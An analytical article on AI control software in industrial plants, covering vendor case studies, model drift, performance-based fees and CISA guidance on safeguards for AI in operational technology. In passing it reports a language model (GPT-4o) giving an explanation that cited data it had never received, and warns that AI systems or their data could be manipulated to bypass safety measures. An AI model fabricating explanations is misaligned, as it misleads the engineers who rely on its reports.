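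The case study describes changes "minute by minute", but an Oxbow manager quoted in Imubit's *Rotary Kiln Optimization with True AI* says the interval is five minutes. Even at five minutes, the software can make about ten adjustments while a piece of coke passes through the kiln. Another Oxbow manager says the software prepares the kiln's temperature for coke that hasn't entered yet. An ordinary feedback loop can't do this because it responds only after a measurement has changed.

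Imubit reports that yield improved by 1% to 3%, natural gas use fell by 15% to 30% and variability fell by 20% to 30%. It gives no baseline, dates or results for individual kilns. Edwards puts the output of a large modern kiln at up to 350,000 tonnes a year, so a 1% to 3% gain at a kiln that size would be 3,500 to 10,500 tonnes from the same raw coke. The gas saving has a smaller effect on total heat use, because gas isn't the main source of heat. If gas supplied 20% of the heat, using 30% less of it would reduce the total by 6%.

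Imubit says yield and energy use trade off in a kiln, so it is a little surprising that both improved. But Edwards notes that replacing some of the gas with oxygen raises yield by reducing the flow of exhaust. Burning less gas could have the same effect, so the two results are at least compatible.

The project reached closed loop six months after it started, according to Imubit's *Using True AI to Revolutionize Operations and Fuel Success*. That is a third of the time Yokkaichi needed, which is encouraging for Lumaril. Imubit also reports that Oxbow now uses AI to run the kilns at all three of its US calcining plants. As at Yokkaichi, the owner's willingness to rely on the software is better evidence that it works than the percentages are.

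### Evonik Oxeno's butene separation

Evonik Oxeno uses hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms to make products including plasticisers, which soften plastics such as PVC. Its published savings come from separating one of these hydrocarbons, 1-butene. Manufacturers mainly use 1-butene in polyethylene, where it makes packaging film harder to tear, according to ChemXplore's *Evonik to Boost 1-Butene Production* (2012).

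Like the butadiene at Yokkaichi, 1-butene takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules. Operators often add a safety margin by making the product purer than customers require. If the specification were 99.0% and the plant ran at 99.5%, the extra half-point would use more steam without earning more money. But a plant that ran at exactly 99.0% would miss the specification whenever the raw material got slightly worse. The aim is to find the smallest safe margin for current conditions.

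Evonik described its system, COMPAS, in November 2026. Engineers simulated the process with physical equations and laboratory data, and checked the simulation against the real plant. They then simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results. A full simulation can take hours, while COMPAS recommends an efficient way to run the plant within seconds. Operators see the recommendation on a dashboard and make the final decision, so COMPAS works in advisory mode. Evonik doesn't list the recommended settings, but in distillation they would normally include how much heat goes in at the bottom of the column and how much condensed liquid returns to the top.

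Evonik uses simulations because plant records cover only a fraction of the possible conditions. Imubit's *AIO Insights & Resources* instead recommends models that learn from a unit's actual behavior rather than its simulated behavior. This approach also has merit, because plant records reflect leaks and worn parts that a simulation leaves out. In practice, both companies use physics and plant data, so they differ less than their marketing suggests.

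Evonik reports about 6% less steam per tonne of product and over 8.8% less carbon dioxide in the first applications, again without giving a baseline. It doesn't explain why emissions fell more than steam. The emissions figure may be a total rather than an amount per tonne. If production fell by 3% while steam per tonne fell by 6%, total steam would fall by 8.8% (0.97 × 0.94 = 0.912), and emissions with it, but the software would have caused only part of that drop. Or the plant may have saved steam from the boiler that emits the most carbon dioxide per tonne of steam. Evonik hopes for long-term savings of 9% to 18%.

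| | Oxbow | Evonik Oxeno |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Calcining petroleum coke | Separating 1-butene |
| Main training data | Operating records | Over a million simulations |
| Who changes the settings | Software, within engineers' limits | Operators |
| Reported results | Yield up 1–3%, gas down 15–30% | Steam per tonne down about 6%, CO₂ down over 8.8% |
| Published baseline | None | None |

Oxbow has automated much more of the decision, but we can't tell from the figures whether this makes its software more valuable, because the processes and the measures are different. In advisory mode, the saving depends on how often operators follow the advice, which Evonik doesn't disclose. If following every recommendation would save 12% and operators followed half of them, the saving would be about 6%. At Oxbow, the software applies every change itself, so no operator checks for a bad set point before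 it reaches the kiln. Checking would be tedious, since one change every five minutes adds up to 288 a day for a single setting.

### Why models go out of date

A process model describes a plant as it was when engineers collected the data. Dirt then builds up in heat exchangers, catalysts weaken, and suppliers change. In a hypothetical example, a model predicts that an extra tonne of steam an hour will warm a column by 4 °C, but after a year of fouling the true figure is 3 °C. To get 6 °C of warming, the controller adds 1.5 tonnes an hour and gets only 4.5 °C. It then measures the shortfall and adds more steam, but the column takes longer to reach its target.

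Refitting the model to the dirty exchanger solves that problem until somebody cleans the exchanger. The controller then adds 2 tonnes of steam to raise the temperature by 6 °C, but it rises by 8 °C.

Changes in business conditions can also make a controller outdated. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) gives the example of a plant that sells everything it can make and is run for maximum output. When demand falls, the goal becomes low costs, so the controller has to work against limits that engineers may never have tested it with.

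With older methods, updating a model usually means step tests, in which engineers change a setting and record how the plant responds. Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* puts the typical cost around 2000 at $250 to $1,000 for each relationship between one setting and one result, based on hundreds of projects by their employer, Honeywell. A large controller can contain hundreds of these relationships, so redoing 300 would have cost $75,000 to $300,000, plus any lost production. Control Global (2020) recommends putting recalibration in the maintenance budget, which makes sense because a plant can easily put off the expense.

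Retraining on ordinary records is cheaper, and Imubit says its models can adapt to changes in feed and equipment this way. It works best for gradual changes that the sensors can detect. But a model retrained only on summer data may get worse at predicting how the plant behaves in winter. If a valve starts to stick, the new model may learn that the valve needs large movements, and the controller will then move it too far once a technician repairs it.

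Closed-loop control also makes retraining harder. If the software always adds gas when damp coke arrives, its adjustments confound the new data, much as operators' decisions confound older records. If Evonik's simulation contains an error, another million runs would only repeat it, so engineers would have to correct the physics first. In either case, a plant should test the new model on recent data and rare past conditions before using it, and keep the old version in case the new one is worse.

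### Do most advanced controls lose their value within three years?

Imubit says, without citing a source, that plants disable roughly 65% of advanced control projects within two to three years if nobody regularly maintains the models. The most likely source is the 2006 Oil & Gas Journal article, which states that 25% of predictive controllers fail within months and another 40% within about three years when they have inadequate support and no monitoring. These add up to 65%, though the match could be a coincidence.

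If the article is the source, Imubit has changed the figure's meaning, because the original 65% was a share of all controllers, not just neglected ones. The article also doesn't explain how the controllers were counted, so the figure can't be traced any further.

Other estimates are no better supported. The same article says that controllers commonly lose half their value within three years. Honeywell's *How to cut your advanced process control costs* (2019) cites an unidentified survey of users in which benefits fell by 30% to 50% over the same period. Friedman's *Audit your APC applications* simply says that half of these systems don't work. Friedman is a consultant, and the others sell software or services to fix the problem.

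The Oil & Gas Journal article cites a Shell survey in which advanced controls were running 86% of the time, and a study of ethylene plants in which the figure was 77%. But a controller can be running and still do very little. Desborough and Miller report that as many as 30% of predictive controllers were out of action, and that operators had restricted a similar number so tightly that they were effectively off.

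The general complaint is believable, partly because a plant owner makes it too. In *Keeping Advanced Process Control (APC) Performance*, Ooyama, Onodera and colleagues describe problems with the systems at their own company, Mitsubishi Chemical. But the three-year deadline is a rule of thumb, not a measured lifetime. Dhaliwal's *Making APC Work* and the 2006 article both attribute the problems more to poor organisation than to flawed technology. For instance, the engineers who built a controller leave and nobody else knows why they chose its limits, which AI that retrains itself would not solve.

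### Where the figures on control loops come from

Another popular claim is that more than 65% of control loops underperform and up to 30% run in manual mode. *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations* (van der Bijl, 2023), a talk about Yokogawa's software at Yokkaichi, attributes this claim only to unnamed "experts".

Nash (2020) traces both numbers to a 1993 article by David Ender, the president of Techmation. Drawing on projects at hundreds of plants, Ender reported that over 30% of controllers were in manual mode and that 65% were badly tuned, or detuned to hide other faults. Nash calls these findings anecdotal because nobody then had the software to check many loops systematically.

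Desborough and Miller describe Honeywell's later assessment of 26,000 PID controllers, which rated 16% excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor. The other 36% were "open loop", meaning in manual mode or stuck at a limit for much of the time. This supports the 65% claim only if the open-loop controllers count as underperforming, and some were meant to be open loop, such as those used only at start-up. Of the controllers that were not open loop, half were acceptable or better. The 65% and 36% figures also overlap, so adding them would double-count some controllers.

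More recent data look much better. Nash's company, Control Station, analysed loops at 116 plants and found that 14% of the loops spent most of their time outside their normal mode and 20% needed tuning. These plants had all bought the company's monitoring software, so they probably looked after their loops better than most. The average plant may well do worse, but a figure from 1993 is poor evidence of how much worse.

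Poorly working control loops make it harder to judge how much AI improved a plant. According to the Oil & Gas Journal article, one of the first steps in installing predictive control is to repair valves, calibrate sensors and retune the PID controllers. If Oxbow or Evonik Oxeno did the same, some of their savings may have come from ordinary maintenance rather than from AI.

### The failures that companies don't publish

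Suppliers and plant owners publish their successes but seldom their failures, because suppliers want more customers and owners have little reason to advertise a bad purchase. Imubit counts over 90 successful deployments but doesn't say how many it attempted, so readers can't tell whether about 95% of its attempts succeeded or only half.

Publications sometimes mention failures in general terms. Hydrocarbon Processing's *The evolving role of AI in process industries* (2026) reports a panel's view that North American companies are cautious partly because earlier digital experiments disappointed them, but it gives no examples. A failure may also become public when a vendor sells the replacement. Rockwell Automation, which replaced an expert system (software that follows experts' rules) at the nickel producer SLN, says the old system was often out of service because it was hard to use and maintain.

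The BP refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland is a more detailed case, though it used conventional predictive control, not AI. Desborough and Miller describe a unit there that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. BP upgraded the unit's controls in 1998 without retesting how the plant responded. That year the unit's raw material and product goals changed, and temperatures in one reactor began to swing. The predictive controller was often stuck at its limits, and the program meant to maximise the feed couldn't run safely.

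BP didn't want to pay for a complete redesign. A consultant ran a small test, updated a few of the models and adjusted the temperature limits. A check of the unit showed that four important PID controllers needed retuning. Throughput rose once the feed program was running again. Honeywell may have been willing to publish the failure because it had a commercial interest in the story and could tell it as a success.

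## Measuring and charging for extra production

Lumaril says customers pay it for the throughput and yield it adds. It hasn't published its contract terms, so outsiders don't know what share it takes or how it measures the gain. Charging this way requires a baseline, an estimate of what the plant would have produced without the software. Nobody can observe that figure, because the plant was running with the software at the time.

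A simple version of the fee would be:

fee = share × margin per tonne × (actual output − baseline output)

Suppose a plastics plant made 1,000 tonnes a month before it installed the software and makes 1,060 now. Each extra tonne earns a margin of $200, and the supplier takes 25% of the margin on extra production. If the plant credits the software with the whole gain, the baseline is 1,000 tonnes and the monthly fee is 0.25 × $200 × 60, or $3,000. If better raw material explains half the gain, the baseline should be 1,030 tonnes and the fee $1,500. In that case the software earned the plant only $6,000 a month, so a $3,000 fee would take half of that instead of the agreed 25%.

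The fee depends on a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either one can change it a lot. A 1% error in the baseline is 10 tonnes, which changes the fee by $500.

The contract also has to define the margin. *American Dynamism*, a guide to manufacturing from the venture capital firm a16z, points out that plants with high fixed costs become much more profitable as volume rises. If the invented plant has fixed costs of $150,000 a month, its first 1,000 tonnes earn an average profit of $50 each. Those tonnes cover the fixed costs, so the next 60 earn the full $200 each and raise the plant's profit by 24%. A fee based on the $50 average would be $750 instead of $3,000.

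Even the higher fee comes to only $36,000 a year. Lumaril would need more than 18,000 plants like this one to reach the $660 million a year that its investors may be hoping for. On the same terms, a plant that gained 6% would have to make about 333,000 tonnes a year to pay Lumaril $1 million. Some products earn far more than $200 a tonne, but small recyclers are unlikely to justify the valuation by themselves.

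### When a plant can't sell more

The formula works only if the plant can sell everything it makes. If it can't, the extra 60 tonnes are worth nothing and the fee should be zero. Running faster might still let the plant cancel an overtime shift, but the contract would need a separate way to measure that saving.

Better yield is valuable even if a plant doesn't sell more. A plant that sells 1,000 tonnes a month at a yield of 90% needs about 1,111 tonnes of raw material. At 92% it needs about 1,087. If raw material costs $300 a tonne, the plant saves roughly $7,200 a month. The saving is smaller if the plant can melt and reuse its scrap.

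Lumaril's founders say the value in US factories is "latent, not absent". Official figures appear to support them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), manufacturers used 77.1% of their capacity in October 2026. At full capacity, the same factories would make about 30% more.

But this is mostly a different kind of gain from the one Lumaril promises. *Capacity Utilization*, a page on the St. Louis Fed's data service, FRED, describes capacity as the most a plant can keep producing on a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime and enough inputs. A plant could therefore use most of its idle capacity with its present settings if it had the orders and the staff. Better settings would raise the capacity itself. If a plant can make 1,000 tonnes and sells 771, software that raises its capacity by 6% will reduce its utilisation from 77.1%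 to 72.7% unless sales grow too. The founders may be right about hidden value, but the utilisation rate can't be used as evidence for it.

Utilisation mostly follows demand. Federal Reserve figures from October, before the latest revision, show manufacturing utilisation at a peak of 85.5% in the late 1980s and a low of 63.4% in 2009. It fell in 2009 because customers stopped ordering, not because operators got worse at running their machines. The current rate is about a point below the average of 78.2% since 1972, so it isn't unusual.

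Demand has probably been soft recently as well. Manufacturing output in October 2026 was only about 3¼% higher than in December 2022. Chinn (2026), in *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant*, notes that the November revision cut the rise since January 2025 from 4% to 2.6%. Slow growth alongside idle capacity is consistent with weak demand, though a shortage of workers or parts could look much the same. A better test would be the plants' own reasons for running below full production, which the Census Bureau collects in a quarterly survey (*About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)*).

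Some plants could sell more right away, which averages don't show, and a few per cent of extra throughput may be worth a great deal to them. Chemical makers as a group look less promising, since their output fell by 1.3% in the year to September 2026, according to Federal Reserve figures from before the revision. Many of them may care more about yield than throughput.

If Lumaril raised output across many factories, the monthly statistics might miss the increase at first. The Federal Reserve estimates about 44% of industrial production, by value added, from production workers' hours because it lacks data on physical output. If software increased output from the same hours, those estimates would reflect the gain only when annual data arrived.

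### How two cooling trials measured savings

An older trial in commercial buildings is a much better example of how to measure what software adds. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google, its AI company DeepMind and Trane, a supplier of building controls, tested AI on two chiller plants. In these plants, chillers work like large refrigerators to cool water, pumps send the water around the buildings to absorb heat, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors.

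Trane's existing controller followed fixed rules about which equipment to run and at what set points. The AI used reinforcement learning to choose 12 settings, which it could update every five minutes, and it was rewarded for reducing energy use.

The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each day of the week was split about evenly between them. The researchers discarded the first two hours after every handover, since a controller could otherwise have looked efficient by letting the building warm up before the other had to cool it. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each set of conditions.

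An invented example shows why they had to match the hours.

| Weather | Existing controller | AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 kWh an hour | 85 kWh an hour | 15% |
| Hot | 200 kWh an hour | 190 kWh an hour | 5% |

Suppose half of the existing controller's hours are hot, compared with 70% of the AI's. The existing controller then averages 150 kWh an hour and the AI 158.5, so the AI appears to use more energy even though it uses less in both kinds of weather. Comparing hours with similar weather removes this error, but the result still depends on how the savings are combined. If 60% of all hours are hot, the average of the hourly percentage savings is 9%, but total energy use falls by only 7.5%, because hot hours use more energy and the AI saves a smaller percentage in them. A contract should pay for kilowatt-hours saved or extra tonnes produced, since an average percentage can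 overstate the supplier's savings.

In the real trials, the AI used about 9% less energy than the existing controller at a university's chiller plant and 13% less at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. It kept to the building managers' limits about as often as the existing controller did. Engineers had tuned the existing controller beforehand, so the AI's savings exclude those from ordinary tuning.

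These percentages may not hold for a whole year. The trials took place between warm and cool seasons, and the AI saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high. Luo and colleagues suggest that the AI has fewer choices to improve when equipment runs near its maximum. The same could be true of factories, which would be a problem for Lumaril. A plant that has sold all its output would value extra throughput most, but it may already be running so close to its limit that better settings add little.

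At one site, the savings also grew during the trial. The AI may have learned from more data, engineers fixed software problems, and autumn weather may have allowed larger savings. The researchers couldn't separate these causes, but a plant deciding whether to extend a contract would want to know which would last.

Some of the difficulties would matter in any factory. Trane's rules had chosen the same settings so consistently that early models predicted energy use from the conditions alone, without using the settings. This resembles the confounding problem in operators' records. Only about 300 new readings arrived each day, although the building managers expected the AI to match the old controller within a few weeks. The team also had to turn the managers' experience into 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, and some combinations of limits left no permitted action.

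The equipment changed too. Temperature sensors drifted, and their readings jumped after recalibration. Chillers lost efficiency as dirt built up and regained it as soon as they were cleaned. In a before-and-after comparison that spanned a cleaning, the gain from cleaning would have looked like an effect of the AI. Because the two controllers alternated daily, both benefited from the cleaning.

The measured result also depends on which equipment is metered. In some conditions, the AI made the cooling towers work harder so that the chillers could work less. Metering only the towers would have shown an increase in energy use, while metering only the chillers would have overstated the savings. The trials measured the whole chiller plant, which still accounts for only part of a building's electricity bill.

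Later evidence is encouraging but comes mostly from data centres. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan and colleagues reported cooling-energy savings of 14% to 21% in 2,000 hours of tests at a working site. Meta reported in 2024 that a controller trained in a simulator cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% in a pilot. Servers give off heat more steadily than shoppers and students do, so data centres are probably easier to control and measure. For commercial buildings, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still relies on the 2022 trials, which it calls "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout".

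### Rules from energy-savings contracts

Companies that install efficient boilers, lighting or controls in return for a share of the savings have argued about baselines for decades. Many use the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol, a set of rules from the non-profit Efficiency Valuation Organization. Its basic equation is:

savings = baseline energy − actual energy ± adjustments

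Routine adjustments cover things expected to vary, such as the weather or the amount a factory produces, and the two sides agree on a formula for them in advance. Non-routine adjustments cover larger changes, such as a new machine or an extra shift, which somebody has to assess when they happen.

The same method would work for a plant's output. Suppose the plastics plant's records from before the software show that monthly output was about:

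baseline = 1,090 − 15 × moisture

Here moisture is the percentage of water in the raw material. At 6% moisture, the baseline is 1,000 tonnes. If drier material arrives at 4%, the baseline rises to 1,030 and the fee for making 1,060 falls to $1,500, without any argument about who deserves the credit. The formula depends on the plant's data, so it can't adjust for moisture if the plant has never measured it.

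The measured gain also depends on the period used as the baseline. A plant may well buy the software after a bad year, and output often recovers from a bad year by itself. Two or three years of records would make a fairer baseline than the last few months, if the equipment hasn't changed much.

The protocol offers four ways to measure savings. The first measures the most important quantity, such as a motor's power, and estimates the rest, such as its running hours. The second is stricter and measures everything that affects the equipment's energy use. The third uses the meter for the whole site, and the fourth uses a simulation calibrated to real data. For a factory, measuring one production line thoroughly would usually be better than using the output of the whole site, where unrelated changes could hide the software's effect.

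Under the protocol's guidance, savings should typically exceed 10% of the baseline when the whole-site meter is the only evidence, so a gain of 3% or 6% may be hard to detect. Suppose monthly output at the plastics plant still has a standard deviation of 40 tonnes after the adjustment for moisture. With a year of records before the software and a year after, and each month independent of the others, a measured gain of 30 tonnes would have a margin of error of about 32 tonnes. The fair monthly fee could then be anywhere from nothing to about $3,100.

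Alternating between running with and without the software, as the cooling trials did, helps with slow changes such as wear, the season or a new manager, because these affect both the on and off periods. It doesn't remove day-to-day noise, so a small gain would still take a long time to confirm. It also reduces production. If the software adds 30 tonnes a month, switching it off on half the days loses 15 of them, or $3,000 of margin. After an initial trial, the plant could switch it off one day in ten and lose $600 a month instead. The days should be chosen by coin toss or by a timetable fixed in advance, so that neither side can pick easy ones.

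Some processes need longer turns, because a recycling line may take hours to clear one material and a batch of medicine can take weeks. Operators may also copy the software's best settings on days when it is switched off, as the customer-support agents did when their assistant went offline. The measured gain would then shrink even though the plant was still benefiting, and Lumaril could reasonably object to losing its fee.

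### What payment by results encourages

Payment by results puts much of the risk on the supplier. If output doesn't rise, the customer pays little or nothing, though it has still spent staff time on the installation and may have lost some production during tests. The lower risk makes the offer attractive to a plant that has never heard of Lumaril. But Lumaril has to pay for installations before it earns anything from them, which is one plausible use for the $66 million.

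The arrangement also gives Lumaril a reason to choose plants that are easy to improve. If it does, its average result would be a poor guide to results at a typical factory.

If the fee depends only on output, the supplier can earn more by wearing out the plant's equipment. Suppose running a motor harder adds 20 tonnes a month, worth $4,000, but makes a $300,000 gearbox last three years instead of six. Each month, the supplier earns another $1,000 and the plant keeps $3,000, but the faster wear costs the plant about $4,170. Plant engineers should set limits on load, temperature and speed that the supplier can't change, and the contract should deduct extra maintenance costs from the gain. Since a gearbox may fail long after the supplier has collected its fee, the plant could also hold back part of each payment until an inspection.

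Energy causes a similar problem if the contract fixes the margin at $200 a tonne. Making the extra 60 tonnes might raise energy costs by $10 on every tonne the plant makes, because the whole line runs faster. That comes to $10,600 a month, which leaves $1,400 of the $12,000 gain. The plant would lose $1,600 after paying the supplier $3,000. If the contract subtracted the metered increase in energy costs before calculating the fee, the fee would be $350. The contract should also count only tonnes that customers accept.

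Disputes over credit for extra production are harder to prevent, because plants rarely change one thing at a time. A plant might repair valves, hire a better supervisor and install Lumaril's software in the same spring. The cleanest solution is to finish the repairs and tuning before measuring the baseline. Both sides should keep a dated log of later changes, and the contract should name an independent engineer to settle disagreements about them.

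The plant should also control the data used to calculate the fee. If it relied only on Monocle, the historian Lumaril gives away, Lumaril would keep the records that determine its own fee. Lumaril would have little to gain from cheating a customer it hoped to keep, but honest mistakes in cleaning data can be just as expensive. The plant could check the bill if it kept a separate copy of the raw readings and had an outside firm calibrate the meters regularly.

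The last difficulty is how long the plant should keep paying. If the baseline rises to 1,060 tonnes after a year, the supplier gets nothing for maintaining the gain and has a reason to hold back some improvement for later. But with a baseline that never changes, the plant could still be paying in ten years for a setting its operators have since learned. A fixed term, with a share that falls each year, would be a reasonable compromise. The contract should also specify whether a plant that cancels the software may keep using the settings it has learned.

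## Government guidance on AI in factory controls

Plants need technical safeguards to stop software from sending dangerous settings, which a contract can't do even if it makes the supplier pay for a worn gearbox. Governments have recently begun to advise on these safeguards. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025, working with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

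The agencies wrote the guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The US government also counts chemicals, food and agriculture as critical, so the advice is relevant to many of the plants that Lumaril wants as customers, including grain elevators. A plastics recycler may fall outside the definition but could use the same advice. The agencies describe every action in the guidance as voluntary, though existing legal duties still apply.

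### The four principles

The agencies ask plants to understand the risks of AI and train staff on them, decide whether AI suits the job, set rules for testing and responsibility, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

A plant could save the most money by deciding whether AI suits the job. CISA advises owners to check whether an established method, such as retuning a control loop, would meet their needs before they buy a newer, more complex one. In the agencies' fictional example, a plant that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead first sets targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. A plant that lets software change set points could likewise start by setting a target for yield and a maximum number of breached limits.

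Most of the agencies' examples of AI close to the machines involve spotting faults, predicting maintenance or advising operators. Lumaril's plan to adjust settings in a closed loop goes further. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, but they don't rule it out. The software at Yokkaichi and Oxbow already works without a person approving each change, which suggests that the advice is stricter than some plants need. However, the agencies were also writing for waterworks and power stations, where a mistake could harm many people outside the plant.

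### Drift, unexplained decisions and bypassed safety

CISA considers model drift, a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the plant changes, a threat to both safety and production. Operators can watch for drift by comparing the model's predictions with measurements. If a model normally predicts a temperature to within 1 °C and its average error over a day reaches 2 °C, operators could return the software to advisory mode until an engineer finds the cause.

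Decisions that nobody can explain take longer to correct. Suppose the software lowers one barrel temperature by 6 °C and scrap rises an hour later. If the software is a neural network, an engineer can see only the readings that went in and the setting that came out. Researchers are working on tools that explain such decisions, but the agencies consider it an open question whether the tools are good enough for operational technology. An explanation can also be false, as it was when GPT-4o cited greenhouse data that it had never received. The engineers at Yokkaichi had a sensible standard of retraining the software if they couldn't explain its behaviour.

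The agencies also warn that someone could manipulate an AI system or its data to get around safety measures. A plant could cause similar harm by accident, for instance by letting software widen the limit on an alarm that keeps interrupting production.

The agencies warn most firmly about large language models. Because these can make up plausible but false information, CISA advises that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies mean physical safety, so a language model could still summarise alarms or suggest a more profitable temperature. The boundary between safety decisions and ordinary control is less clear in a running plant. For example, the target level in a drum is an ordinary set point, but it becomes a safety matter if the drum starts leaking. When this happened in the simulated acetone plant, a language model lowered the target and brought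 the plant to a stop sooner.

Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so the same readings can produce different answers, which makes testing harder. A model that makes an unacceptable suggestion 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 tests without making one. If it made a suggestion every five minutes, almost three a day would be unacceptable. A plant would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Models have improved a lot since the agencies wrote their advice, which should make mistakes rarer, but a plant still has to measure the failure rate.

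### Safeguards for software that changes set points

The extruder zone at 180 °C shows how these precautions could work together. The plant's engineers might allow set points between 170 and 190 °C, and a change of no more than 2 °C every five minutes. The PLC can enforce both limits with one line of arithmetic:

new set point = min(max(r, 170, s − 2), 190, s + 2)

Here r is the software's request and s is the present set point. If a bug made the software request 230 °C every five minutes, the PLC would accept 182, then 184, and stop at 190 after 20 minutes. An operator would have some time to notice, and the zone would never go above a target the engineers have approved. The limits belong in the PLC because a bug in the supplier's software could disable any limits kept in that software.

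Separate limits on each setting may not be enough. A barrel at 190 °C may be fine at full speed but burn the plastic when the screw turns slowly, because the material stays hot longer. The PLC would need a rule that lowers the maximum temperature at low speeds.

Some suppliers describe safeguards of this kind. Siemens' *Industrial Artificial Intelligence Orchestration Layer* checks each AI suggestion against the machine's state, its interlocks and the plant's rules before anything reaches a PLC. Phaidra, which sells AI control, describes checks on plant-wide limits, such as temperature and pressure, and on individual equipment. Both companies are promoting their own products, but a customer can at least ask to see these checks work. The web page in Lumaril's name that promises to change set points and logic doesn't mention safeguards. The company may well have them, since careful plant operators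 would insist on them, but it hasn't described them publicly.

Limits on set points don't help if a faulty thermocouple gives the PID loop a wrong reading, so the plant still needs its separate safety system. Keeping the two systems separate makes accidents much rarer. Suppose the normal controls fail dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond 1% of the time. If the two fail independently, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If one control failure in ten also disables the safety system, perhaps because the two systems share a sensor, an accident happens about once in 92 years.

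Safety systems must still meet existing standards when a factory uses AI, as Belliardi points out in a presentation on standards for AI in manufacturing. The agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the strict safety requirements of operational technology. So the simplest approach is to keep AI out of the safety system.

CISA recommends testing the software on separate equipment before using it on a live machine. Engineers can start with a rough simulation, which is quick to run, and then connect real controllers to a simulated process. A small recycler can't buy a spare extruder for tests, but it may be able to afford a spare PLC. The tests should include the faults operators worry about, such as a stuck sensor, a lost connection or a sudden load of wet material. Even many successful runs under normal conditions would reveal little about how the software handles these faults.

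Once the software is running, the plant needs to log the software's inputs and decisions. The agencies want each AI system to have its own identity in the log, so that nobody confuses its actions with those of a person or another machine. If a zone moved from 180 to 182 °C at 14:05, an engineer should be able to see whether the software or an operator changed it, what the sensors read at the time and which version of the model was running. The log would also help with retraining the model and with disputes over the supplier's fee.

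Alarms need testing too, because too many false ones distract operators. Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose a serious fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of faults but raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. Over 10,000 hours, it would raise about 110 alarms, but only nine or ten would be real, and operators would soon stop hurrying to check them.

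If a heater is slowly failing, software that adjusts settings may keep compensating for it, which hides the problem until the software reaches the limit of its permitted range and an operator has to take over. An alarm would be especially useful before that point. It could sound when the software has used most of its range, for example if a zone's set point stays above 188 °C for an hour.

The plant also needs a way to run without the AI. CISA recommends deciding in advance how badly the AI must perform before control returns to ordinary automation or to people. The PLC can keep the last good set point during a short break in the connection, but a setting for dry material may be wrong once wet material arrives. After ten minutes, the PLC could move gradually to a cautious standard setting and alert the operator. The agencies suggest that contracts let the plant turn AI features off, and that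 customers ask whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection.

Operators need manual skills to take over from the AI, but the agencies warn that people who rely on it may lose those skills and miss safety information that the AI also misses. They recommend training staff to check its output against other sensors and what they notice themselves, such as a machine's vibration. Regular manual shifts would also help. If a plant switches the software off one day in ten to measure its effect, an operator who works 200 shifts a year will get about 20 shifts of practice at no further cost. Most of those shifts will be uneventful, so operators would also need to practise emergencies in a simulator.

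### Why control logic needs stricter checks

A bad set point usually shows its effects within minutes or hours, but a bad change to control logic can stay hidden for much longer. If an edit removes the rule that keeps the screw from turning in a cold barrel, nothing will look wrong while the barrel is hot. A plant that starts from cold once a month might run for weeks before a cold start exposes the mistake, possibly by breaking the screw.

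Program edits are also harder to test than set-point changes. An engineer can test a range of 170 to 190 °C by trying both ends and several points in between, but a program with 20 on-off inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations, before counting the order in which they occur. A bad edit is also harder to reverse, because the engineer needs a reliable copy of the old program rather than just the old set point.

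For AI that updates control logic, CISA recommends points at which a person has to step in, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a conflicting reading from another sensor. CISA wrote its later and more detailed security advice, *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (29 April 2026), with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State. Zero trust means that a network doesn't trust users or devices just because they are inside it. CISA advises plants to assume that an intruder has got in and to limit what that intruder could do.

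The advice is mainly for US government organisations, but any plant can follow it. CISA says that applying office security rules wholesale to industrial equipment is neither reasonable nor feasible, because a security measure that locks out an operator in an emergency could cause an accident. It therefore calls emergency access non-negotiable.

One recommendation that suits set-point software well is to set read and write permissions separately for each data point in a PLC. On the extruder, the software might have permission to write four barrel temperatures and the screw speed, and to read everything else. It would then be unable to change alarm limits, even by mistake.

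Changes to the control system itself should go through a formal review. Engineers check whether the change will work, safety staff look for new dangers, and operations and maintenance staff consider how it will affect their work. A manager then authorises it, and the plant makes a full backup immediately before and after the change. CISA also recommends requiring more than one proof of identity for logic changes on critical systems. One of these is often physical presence, such as using the key on a PLC.

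No plant could review every set point this way. At one change every five minutes, even ten-minute reviews would take 48 hours of work a day. Engineers can instead approve a range once and let the software adjust the set point within it. Logic changes should be rare enough for people to review each one. If Lumaril's software needed to rewrite logic too often for that, the plant would have good reason to refuse.

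| Access | When a mistake shows | What people approve | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the historian | When somebody acts on it | Which data leave the plant | Ignore the analysis |
| Change set points | Usually minutes to hours | A range and a maximum rate of change | Restore the old value |
| Rewrite control logic | Possibly weeks later | Every change | Reload a tested backup |

A supplier's engineers may need remote access to install logic changes. Plants often open this access only for an agreed maintenance period, and CISA recommends recording what people do during it. Software that changes set points all day can't be limited to a short maintenance period, so narrow permissions are more important.

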